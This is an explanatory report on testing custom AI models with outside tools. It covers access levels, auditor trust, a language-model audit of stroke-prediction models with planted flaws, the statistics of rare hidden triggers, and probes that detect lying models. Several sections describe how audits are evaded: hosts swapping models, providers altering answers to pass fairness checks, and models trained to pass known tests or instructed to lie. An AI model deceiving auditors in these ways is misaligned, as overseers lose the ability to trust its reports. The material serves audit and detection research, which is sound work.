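# Testing custom AI models with outside diagnostic tools: access, trust and integration limits

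## Custom models, outside testers and levels of access

Suppose an insurance company downloads an openly available language model, trains it further on its own claims letters, and uses it to draft replies to customers. Most drafts are fine, but some refuse claims that the policy plainly covers. Nobody at the company can say why, so it asks an outside firm to find out what is wrong with the model.

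A custom model is one that its owner brings to someone else's tool for testing. The owner may have adapted it from another model, as the insurer did, or trained it from scratch. What the outside firm can learn depends heavily on whether it can see the model's replies, the numbers inside it, the letters used to train it, or some mixture of these.

### Owner, host and tester

The owner controls the model, the host runs it on its computers, and the tester is the outside party or tool that examines it. One party can fill two roles. An insurer that runs its model on its own servers is both owner and host, and a cloud company that sells a testing tool for the models on its machines is both host and tester. If the insurer instead adapted a closed model through a provider's interface, the provider would be the host, and the insurer could not give a tester the model's internals because it would not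 have them.

Access tends to follow from role, though only loosely. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a company's own teams see everything, trusted outside auditors see part of the internals, and independent researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats role and access separately, since the same party may hold different access in different cases. In its hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and prompts, the model's provider has the internals and the training data, and a regulator has only the harmful outputs. Only the provider can check directly whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. Separating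 role from access is useful for custom models, because an owner who holds the whole model can give a small outside firm access that normally stays in-house.

### The numbers a tester might ask for

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone may download and modify. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and could well be the insurer's starting point.

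A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it computes. gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion of them in a 12.8 GiB file, which fits on a memory stick. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing an input, so they change with the input while the weights stay the same. For each token, gpt-oss-20b passes a list of 2,880 activations through 24 layers, each of which updates the list. A 500-token letter therefore produces about 35 million activations from that list alone.

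The model converts its final list of activations into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. It then converts the logits z into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Suppose the text so far is "Your claim is" and only three tokens can follow, "approved" with a logit of 4, "denied" with 3 and "pending" with 1. Their probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035, and the logarithms of these, the log-probabilities, are about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. A tester who can read log-probabilities learns how likely "pending" is from one query, while a tester who sees only replies would have to ask about a hundred times to see it three or four times.

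Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model. It can change every weight, or leave the base unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common adapter method comes from *LoRA* (2021), which cut the number of trained weights for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of up to 10,000. *S-LoRA* (2023) writes the fine-tuned weights as W' = W + AB, where W is a grid of base weights and A and B are two thin grids whose shared dimension r, the rank, is small. For example, a grid of 2,880 by 4,096, a size that occurs in gpt-oss-20b, holds about 11.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 together hold 55,808.

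If the base model is public, the insurer can send the tester just the adapter, and the tester can download the rest. If the insurer has merged the adapter into the base weights, the tester can subtract the public weights from the merged ones to recover the change. Both methods require the exact version of the base model, and neither works if the provider does not release the base weights.

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from what the tester can observe. The tester of the insurer's model might collect activations for a thousand letters about covered claims and a thousand about uncovered ones, then train a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds on new letters, the model contains the information about cover even when its draft refuses the claim. The fault then probably lies somewhere after the model reads the policy, though this isn't certain because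 a model can contain information without using it.

### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as log-probabilities or selected activations, or the ability to fine-tune the model through an interface. White-box access lets the tester read and use the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how much a small change in each weight or input would change the output). Outside-the-box access covers information about the model: training data, code, documents and conversations with staff. It is separate from the other three, so a tester can have extensive outside-the-box access without being able to query the model.

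| What the tester wants to do | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read log-probabilities | No | If the interface returns them | Yes | No |
| Train probes on activations | No | Only on the activations that the interface returns | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune the model | No | Sometimes, on the tester's own data | Yes, with any training objective | No |
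| Compare checkpoints (saved versions from before and after training) | By their replies, if the host serves both | By replies and any exposed internals | By subtracting the weights | Only through records of what changed |
| Inspect training data | No | No | No | Yes |

Published definitions of access levels differ on borderline cases, so it helps to check what a report means by "grey-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access and viewing the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a grey-box investigator as having logs, prompts and records of the model's actions, but no access to its internals. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) distinguish darker and lighter shades of grey-box access, and place safety comparisons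 from before and after fine-tuning near the lighter end.

### The case against queries alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) is the best-known argument for deeper access, but it describes an earlier state of the field. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on queries, supplemented by at most some documentation.

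Much of their case is about how hard it is to find failures. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the tester has to guess which ones are relevant. Queries can reveal a failure, but the tester can't rule out failures with any finite number of them without making further assumptions. If the insurer's model refuses every claim that mentions one postcode, a tester with no reason to try that postcode will miss the problem. With gradients, the tester can at least direct the search by seeing which changes to the input push the model towards a refusal.

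A tester using a plain interface also cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter added by the host. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached the answer. Queries can reveal a failure but not its cause, so the owner can only train the model on the bad examples and hope that this fixes the problem.

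Casper and colleagues illustrate the white-box alternative with sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user. A tester worried that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently could compare as many replies as the budget allows. Finding that no classifier could predict the user's stated political side from the model's activations would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers in this way. But a classifier may fail only because it is weak, and Casper and colleagues themselves call such methods imperfect. They also base their argument on a survey of techniques, while later experiments measured the gain from access directly.

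By contrast, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should get, because it exposes no trade secrets, costs little, and lets one standard test cover many systems even as those systems change. They accept that it has blind spots and that auditors often need log-probabilities or other extras, but think auditors often don't need access to the whole training pipeline. The two papers therefore differ mainly over where to start. For a custom model, being able to use one test on many systems matters less, since the owner wants a diagnosis of one particular model.

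### A finer scale

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time. It then combines the three into levels, each of which includes everything in the previous level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, a version without safety training, chain of thought, a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
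| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Adds settings used in deployment and a detailed account of the internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, logits and fine-tuning with a custom objective | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

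The time testers get should have its own column. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, which is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to build new ones. Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of activations as grey-box, but they set the boundary between AL2, their grey-box level, and AL3 just above log-probabilities, so a tester at AL2 could not train a probe on activations.

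They wrote the scale for the largest developers and tied it to their own reading of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they admit is open to interpretation. The scale fits custom models awkwardly. The insurer that fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b can offer AL3 access to the model, because it has the weights, and can also share its own claims letters. But it cannot offer the base model's training data, which OpenAI describes only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. An insurer that had fine-tuned a closed model through an interface would have its claims letters but not the model's weights.

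### Three questions of trust

The owner needs to be able to trust the tester with the model, because the owner can't take back a copied weight file, and even partial access leaks information. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. For example, gpt-oss-20b computes its 201,088 logits from 2,880 activations, so the lists of logits vary in only 2,880 independent directions, however many queries a tester sends. A tester with enough complete lists can count those directions. The number of activations is already known for a public model, but it might be secret for one that the owner built from scratch.

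Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", where the tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. They also suggest secure rooms on the owner's premises and confidentiality contracts, and think such measures could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level posed by a company's own employees. Tlaie and Farrell, however, see remote tests as exposed to theft and tampering. They prefer on-site tests but consider them unfeasible for now.

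The tester also needs to know whether it can trust the file and the interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes hosts that, when their machines are overloaded, swap in a weaker model or one with its weights rounded to fewer digits without telling anyone. This undercuts an advantage that Cen and Alur claim for black-box tests, that the evidence definitely belongs to the system under test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no reliable way to attest which version of a model gave an answer. A file is easier to verify because the tester can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The tester can use hashes to prove that two files are identical, but not that the insurer's customers are getting answers from the model in that file.

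Honest mistakes in setting up a test can distort the results as much as a swapped model can. Conversations with gpt-oss need to follow a particular format, and OpenAI says using it correctly is critical to getting the models' best performance. A tester who gets the format wrong may report faults in the set-up as faults in the model.

The reader of a test report is often a customer or regulator who had no part in the test and must decide whether to trust the results. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods it used, and that a shallow audit can do harm by creating unfounded trust. A finding of "no serious faults" is weak evidence after three days of queries, but stronger after two months with the weights. Yet reporting is inconsistent, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the contracts that set the scope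 of a test and the right to publish are usually confidential. Vadlamani and colleagues add that products can be built to pass a known test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were.

It also matters who pays the tester. Cen and Alur call auditors "external" if the audited organisation pays them and "third-party" if it does not. The insurer's tester is external, so a customer whose claim the model rejected would have good reason to ask who decided what the test would cover.

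## Finding planted flaws in stroke-prediction models through queries alone

Casper and colleagues argued that a tester who can only send queries has to guess where a model fails. How much this matters depends on how many places there are to look. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that having to guess hardly mattered in a test on models that predict how stroke patients will fare. A hospital might well build or buy such a model, which takes 25 facts about a patient and returns one number, the patient's risk.

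### The models and their flaws

The data come from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. *The International Stroke Trial database* (Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska, 2011) opened the records to other researchers. Liu and Yang trained their models on the 11,749 patients enrolled up to March 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 enrolled later. The models predicted two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months.

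For each outcome, they trained four kinds of model: a logistic regression (essentially a weighted sum of the inputs), an explainable boosting machine (a sum of separate curves, mostly one per input), gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and a neural network. All eight models were about equally accurate. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, each model gave the first a higher risk score about 79% of the time.

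The models output log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted risk. Liu and Yang made a flawed copy of a model f by adding a function δ to its output, so that f'(x) = f(x) + δ(x) for a patient x. They made three such copies of each of the 8 clean models, one for each kind of flaw, for a total of 24 flawed models.

| Flaw | δ(x) | Share of patients affected | Audits that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
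| Subgroup with risk set too low | −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision | 6% to 13% | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with that factor at its reference value | 1% to 96% | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | +1.0 or −1.0 above some cut point in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke | 24% to 66% | 24 of 24 |

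A shift of −1.0 in log-odds lowers a predicted risk of 40% to about 20%. In the reversal, if drowsiness normally adds 0.8 to a patient's log-odds, δ is −1.6, so the flawed model subtracts 0.8 instead.

The auditor, OpenAI's flagship language model GPT-6 Astra, examined each of the 32 models in three separate sessions. It could only write short programs that called a function named predict, which took a table of invented patients and returned the model's log-odds for each. Liu and Yang prompted Astra to describe the model and list its problems in a form that a program could check, but did not mention planted flaws. They fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first run.

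In a final review, the researchers noticed that the tool's error messages showed the layer of code that added the flaw, so a single failed call could have revealed it. They fixed this and afterwards searched the record of every call for attempts to look inside the tool. They found none in the query-only runs.

### What the auditor found

Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, usually in about 15 minutes and a dozen calls. A reported subgroup counted as a find only if it overlapped enough with the planted one, and a reported step counted only if it was near the right cut point and in the right direction.

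The 72 runs provide only as much evidence as 24 independent runs, because the three runs on each model always agreed. Liu and Yang corrected for this with the formula n/(1 + (m−1)ρ), where n is the number of runs, m the number per model and ρ the correlation between runs on the same model. Here that is 72/(1 + 2×1), or 24, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. Astra missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversals, and missed it all three times.

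Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, a simpler formula that imitates the model's predictions. The owner can inspect the surrogate when the model itself is closed. Astra's surrogates were sums of linear terms, products of two inputs and "hinge" terms such as 0.03 × max(age − 70, 0), which adds nothing up to age 70 and 0.3 at age 80. R² measures a surrogate's quality as the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that it reproduces. Astra's surrogates had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a formula fitted by a human analyst.

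That comparison makes Astra look somewhat better than it is, because its surrogates had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang concede that no clinician would take in 128 terms at a glance. A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss a rare fault. Astra's surrogates differed from the models by 0.126 log-odds on average, and a planted shift of 1.0 that affected one patient in a thousand would change that average by at most 0.001.

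Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary audit script that, like Astra, used only queries. It found all 24 flaws, slightly more than Astra did. But they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of ten risk factors whose direction of effect doctors have established, whereas Astra had to design its own search and supply its own medical knowledge. An early version of the script found no planted subgroup in a trial on simulated outcomes, so they changed its search method before the real audits.

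But Astra's prompt named the same three kinds of problem. Neither result shows what an auditor would find if nobody knew in advance what kind of flaw to look for, as with the insurer with the puzzling refusals.

### False reports

Astra listed 1,132 problems besides the planted ones. A program could check 1,089 of them against the model, and 60% of those failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

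Part of the trouble was that the check tested only whether the model showed the problem on average, with a size of at least 0.25 log-odds. Many of Astra's reports described smaller problems or ones that affected only certain patients, so Liu and Yang sorted the failures again after seeing the results.

| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Real, but small or limited to some patients | Not found in the model |
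|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 459 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 491 | 164 |

On this reading, only 15% of the reports were wrong about the model. Liu and Yang chose the thresholds for this figure after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the original 60%, but it makes sense given where the reports came from. Boosted trees and explainable boosting machines predict in steps by construction, and they drew around 20 reports per run, against 1.5 for the logistic regressions. The 15% is also an average, and Liu and Yang could find no basis for more than half of the checkable claims that a risk factor pointed the wrong way, which a hospital would probably take most seriously.

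The order of the list is of some help, since Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of them the first item was not in the model. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious flaw. Among 100 models, Astra would put the flaw first for nine or ten, but it would also list problems for about 79 of the 90 sound ones. The owner can't tell from the list alone whether a model is flawed or sound.

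Confirming that a model is healthy seems hard in general. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but cleared only 2 of 5 healthy ones without being pressed for a verdict.

Liu and Yang suggest letting the language model propose problems and having a program check each one before a person reads it. The checks add little work, since they need only more queries. In their study, they would still have left between four and five reports per run, most of them about steps.

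They also asked Astra for relationships in the clean models that a doctor would not expect, in case a model had learned something new about stroke. Of 601 such relationships, 11% held up in the later patients, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Astra mostly described noise the models had picked up in training. Its descriptions may have been accurate, but the owner learns little about patients from them.

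### What the weights added

For the two clean neural networks, Liu and Yang repeated the audit with the weights loaded into Astra's tool. The surrogates' mean R² rose only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.951. The planted flaws were in the tool, outside the networks, so this comparison can't show whether access to the weights helps find flaws.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted a flaw by training a network of 209 weights on simulated patient records. The records left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. Astra identified the group in all three runs with access to the weights and in all three without it. It also described networks of up to 38,401 weights equally well with or without that access, provided that it could run calculations.

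Liu and Yang caution that these networks are smooth and have few inputs, which may make them easy to analyze from outside. The networks are also tiny; gpt-oss-20b has over 500,000 times as many weights as the largest of them.

### From 25 inputs to free text

One of the flaws that Astra found reversed the effect of being unconscious, so it affected only 1% of the trial's patients. Astra could still find it because "unconscious" is one of the 25 named inputs, and Astra could set it to 1 for any number of invented patients. The flaw that Astra missed affected 18% of patients but changed their predictions much less.

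The tester of a stroke model starts with a complete list of the model's inputs. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no, and a program can quickly try all 210 pairs and 1,330 triples of these. The other four are numbers, which the tester can vary one at a time. This makes it easy to spot a fault such as a prediction that drops by a full unit between the ages of 78 and 79 with everything else held fixed.

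A language model has no such list. gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary gives about 20 billion pairs of tokens, and there are about 10^53 possible ten-token prompts. Most of these are gibberish that no customer would send, but nobody has a list of the sensible ones. The fault may also depend on something that no single token conveys, such as the order of events in a claim. And the tester can't vary a letter's text gradually, as they can vary an age, because changing a sentence usually changes several things at once.

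A language model's output is also harder to use. The predict function returns an exact number, so a single comparison can show a shift of 0.1. A language model's reply is sampled from many possible replies, and someone has to judge whether it counts as a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found many prompts that produce a harmful reply less than 1% of the time, so one harmless reply is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. They estimated this probability for each prompt in a small set and extrapolated from the ten highest. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten. However, most of their experiments needed log-probabilities, which require grey-box access.

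Narrow flaws can be hard to find even when a model has few inputs. Nusrat and Nusrat's networks had only eight inputs. Three of the networks had a hidden trigger that made them wrongly approve requests with a missing anatomical structure if the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Given the input ranges Nusrat and Nusrat used, about one random request in 400 would meet both conditions. Claude found the trigger in one of the three networks, but it found all 15 of the broader flaws.

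In the insurer's case, a refused postcode could be a narrower trigger still, appearing in, say, one letter in 10,000. A tester who reads the replies to 1,000 random letters would then have less than a 10% chance of seeing that postcode even once. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the number of queries needed to hit such a trigger with probability 1 − η as ln(1/η)/ε, where ε is the trigger's frequency. For a 95% chance, that is about 30,000 letters.

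Srivastava proves that a tester who chooses letters carefully does no better than one who picks them at random if the trigger was itself placed at random, because earlier answers give no hint about where to look next. But this is a worst case, and real faults usually have a cause. If the claims letters used for training included a run of fraud cases from one postcode, somebody who could see those letters might think of testing that postcode.

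### How much a clean test record rules out

Suppose the tester draws 1,000 letters at random from the insurer's post and finds no wrongful refusal. If the model fails on a share p of all letters, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003, and it is smaller for any higher p, so 0.003 is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

For n tests without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

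Across a million letters, a rate of 3/1,000 means 3,000 wrongful refusals. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the 1,000 tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to three refusals in a million letters would take a million clean tests. A single failure increases the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automated control systems, needs 45 clean trials to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and 77 if one of the trials fails.

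The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the tester took 50 real letters and reworded each 20 times, the versions of one letter might well pass or fail together, as the three audits of each stroke model did. In the worst case, the 1,000 tests are equivalent to only 50 independent ones, and the bound is about 6%. If every test passes, the tester cannot measure this dependence, because there are no failures to compare.

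Developers' reports can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result based on repeated attempts at one task and an Anthropic result that counts tasks with 30 attempts each. Neither count can simply be used as n. A reported failure rate of 0% gives no bound if the number of tests is missing.

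The test letters must also resemble the letters that the model will get in use. Suppose ten of the 1,000 test letters concerned storm damage, but after a bad winter a tenth of incoming letters do. Ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on storm letters. Storm failures alone could then affect 2.6% of all incoming letters, almost nine times the original bound. The 3/n rule also doesn't apply to letters that the tester picked because they looked risky. Astra picked its queries this way, which is good for finding a flaw but gives no failure rate if the search finds nothing.

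Using records of real use helps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, though it had to leave out conversations with attached files and those of users who had not agreed. If the tester knows how the test letters differ from those received in real use, it can also correct for the difference by giving more weight to the kinds of letter that the test under-represents. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do so without losing the guarantee, as long as the difference is not too large.

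Whoever grades the replies has to recognise a failure, too. A grader who overlooks half of the wrongful refusals doubles the bound, to 6/1,000.

An owner can prepare for failures it has already seen, so it may care less about the overall failure rate than about new kinds of failure. Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session will show a new kind. They tried their method on records of AI coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed an average of 3,045 reliably labeled sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. By the 3/n rule, 30 tests without a failure would be enough to put the overall failure rate below 10%, but these agents failed often, and new kinds of failure kept appearing.

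## Three audit tasks compared by access, data and computing power

A tester who has used up the agreed queries without settling the owner's question can ask for more queries or for access to the model's internals. Owners tend to resist giving that access, because the internals can reveal trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much extra queries, access and the tester's computing power each help on three tasks. Extra queries helped more than access for measuring unequal treatment of two groups, while access helped more for the other two tasks, detecting substituted answers and detecting lies.

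### How the method works

In place of a human tester, Goyal and colleagues use a probe, here a small neural network. The method has seven steps:

1. Choose the property to measure, such as the difference between a model's approval rates for two groups.
2. Choose a score for the tester's work, such as the average error of the estimate.
3. Design a probe that turns what the tester can see into an estimate of the property.
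4. List the tester's resources and several amounts of each.
5. Train and score a probe for every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations with equal scores.

Level curves work like contour lines on a map, here with access on one axis and the number of queries on the other. If a curve connects a point with little access and many queries to one with more access and few queries, the tester can substitute queries for access without making the audit worse. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

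The lowest level of access is the model's output alone. The next level adds the logit or log-probabilities, and further levels add the activations of the hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. Computing power here means the number of weights in the probe, not the computation needed to run the model or the effort spent deciding what to ask it. The probes don't choose their queries, whereas GPT-6 Astra designed its own in the stroke audits.

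The researcher must know the right verdict for every example to train and score the probes. A tester in the field doesn't know it, so the curves have to come from models whose faults are known in advance. A better probe might also do more with the same resources, so each score is a minimum for what a tester could achieve.

### Fairness gaps

The first property is the fairness gap, the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the insurer's model refuses 20% of claims from customers aged 40 or over and 12% from younger ones, the gap is 0.08.

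Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each had 865 weights and took five inputs, one of which marked the group. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for a large gap during training and penalised others for it. They then trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and used it to estimate the gaps of 253 new ones. For each estimate, the probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses to them.

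More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 weights. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. The only difficulty is estimating two averages from a limited number of queries. If both groups have refusal rates near one half, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.1 with 50 queries per group and 0.01 with 5,000.

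The effect of computing power is less likely to carry over to real audits. The main probes received the raw inputs and a measure of distance between every pair of queries, a total of 5,450 numbers for 100 queries. A probe with 500 weights can't give each number its own weight. Three other ways of presenting the data produced similar results, but none included the model's average prediction for each group. A tester who has the predictions can subtract one group's average from the other's without a probe.

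### Substituted answers

All this assumes that the answers are genuine. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* how little cheating it takes to pass a fairness audit. If a model's gap is 0.01 over the limit and the audit has 200 queries per group, the provider has to change only two answers.

In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the probe has to detect such a change. They trained 1,500 more small classifiers and imagined a developer who receives a query x but returns the model's response to a different input, x̃. To flip the prediction with a response that still looks natural, the developer picks the input closest to x that has the opposite prediction and about the same confidence. At higher levels of access, the developer also hands over the activations for x̃ as if they belonged to x.

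With predictions alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or weights it had. A "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it, so the probe could recognise a wrong one only if it had learned how the model behaves. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing and the first one by 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance. The first hidden layer works directly on the input, so it plausibly keeps traces of x̃ that later layers have lost.

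These numbers depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In another version, the developer simply picked the closest input with the opposite prediction. Such inputs lie just across the model's decision boundary, where logits are close to zero, so the logit alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

They also depend on an odd kind of access, in which the developer reveals activations but not the model. A tester with the weights could run x through the model and compare the result with the reported answer. A developer willing to misreport an answer might also invent activations to match. Goyal and colleagues expect inventing activations to be harder than changing an answer, but they didn't test this.

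A tester without access to a model's internals can still catch altered answers by checking them against another source. Godinot and colleagues consider a tester who mixes in k control queries whose true answers are already known, for instance from the provider's public service. If the provider alters m of n answers and can't recognise the controls, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. With 20 controls among 400 queries, the chance is 64% if the provider alters 20 answers, but only about 10% if it alters two. They propose making the provider answer a much larger set of queries and using encryption to hide which answers the tester will use. The provider then has to alter many more answers to be sure of passing. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) also relies on a second source of answers. The AUROC of 0.50 therefore applies to a tester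 who has nothing to compare each answer with.

### Lies told on instruction

The third task uses four public language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and lying replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true. Many also include a separate instruction to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it normally gets right.

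Goyal and colleagues trained separate probes for each model. The probes' input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. With more access, the input also included eight numbers summarising the log-probabilities of the reply, and with further access, activations from up to six depths of the model. The table gives the mean AUROC over 64 runs for the largest probes.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, with log-probabilities | 100 transcripts, with log-probabilities and one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, with log-probabilities and one hidden layer |
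|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, a tester can reach 0.90 with either 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers or 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. At that level, adding one layer had the same effect as increasing the data at least thirtyfold. No combination tested without a hidden layer averaged much above 0.90, and reaching 0.98 required both a hidden layer and the larger set of transcripts. A strictly black-box tester, who also lacks log-probabilities, reached only 0.86.

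The number of transcripts needed to make up for the lack of hidden layers also varies by model. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers beat 100 transcripts with one hidden layer, while on Gemma the two were practically equal.

Most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Mistral seemed to be an exception, because its results kept improving with deeper layers, but compression may explain this. To suit small probes, the researchers compressed the 5,120 activations of each Mistral layer into 256 numbers. A simple linear classifier given all the activations of the layer nearest the output scored 0.994, slightly more than the probes scored with compressed activations from all six layers.

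Data may be more valuable than these results suggest. Each model's training transcripts covered only about 300 statements, so later transcripts mostly repeated statements the probe had already been trained on.

The comparison probably also overstates the advantage of using the hidden layers. The probe never received the instruction to deceive, but the instruction was in the model's context when the researchers recorded the activations. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise an order to deceive, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. The text-only probe was weak because it received only word counts reduced to 128 numbers and the length of the text, with no information about word order. A human tester could have looked up some of what Llama said, such as its lie that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine.

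### Other kinds of lie

Testers rarely have labelled examples of the exact kind of lie they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. In the first, a user who announces a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a question about weapons or hacking, and the model falsely denies it. In the second, such a user asks for the answer, and the model picks a wrong multiple-choice option. In the third, the model describes its character as the opposite of what it normally claims.

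With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar lies and 0.67 on the new ones. The table has gaps because Liars' Bench doesn't have every kind of lie for every model.

| Kind of lie and access | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False denial of knowledge, full access | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Wrong letter, text and log-probabilities | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.76 | – |
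| Wrong letter, full access | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| False self-description, full access | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

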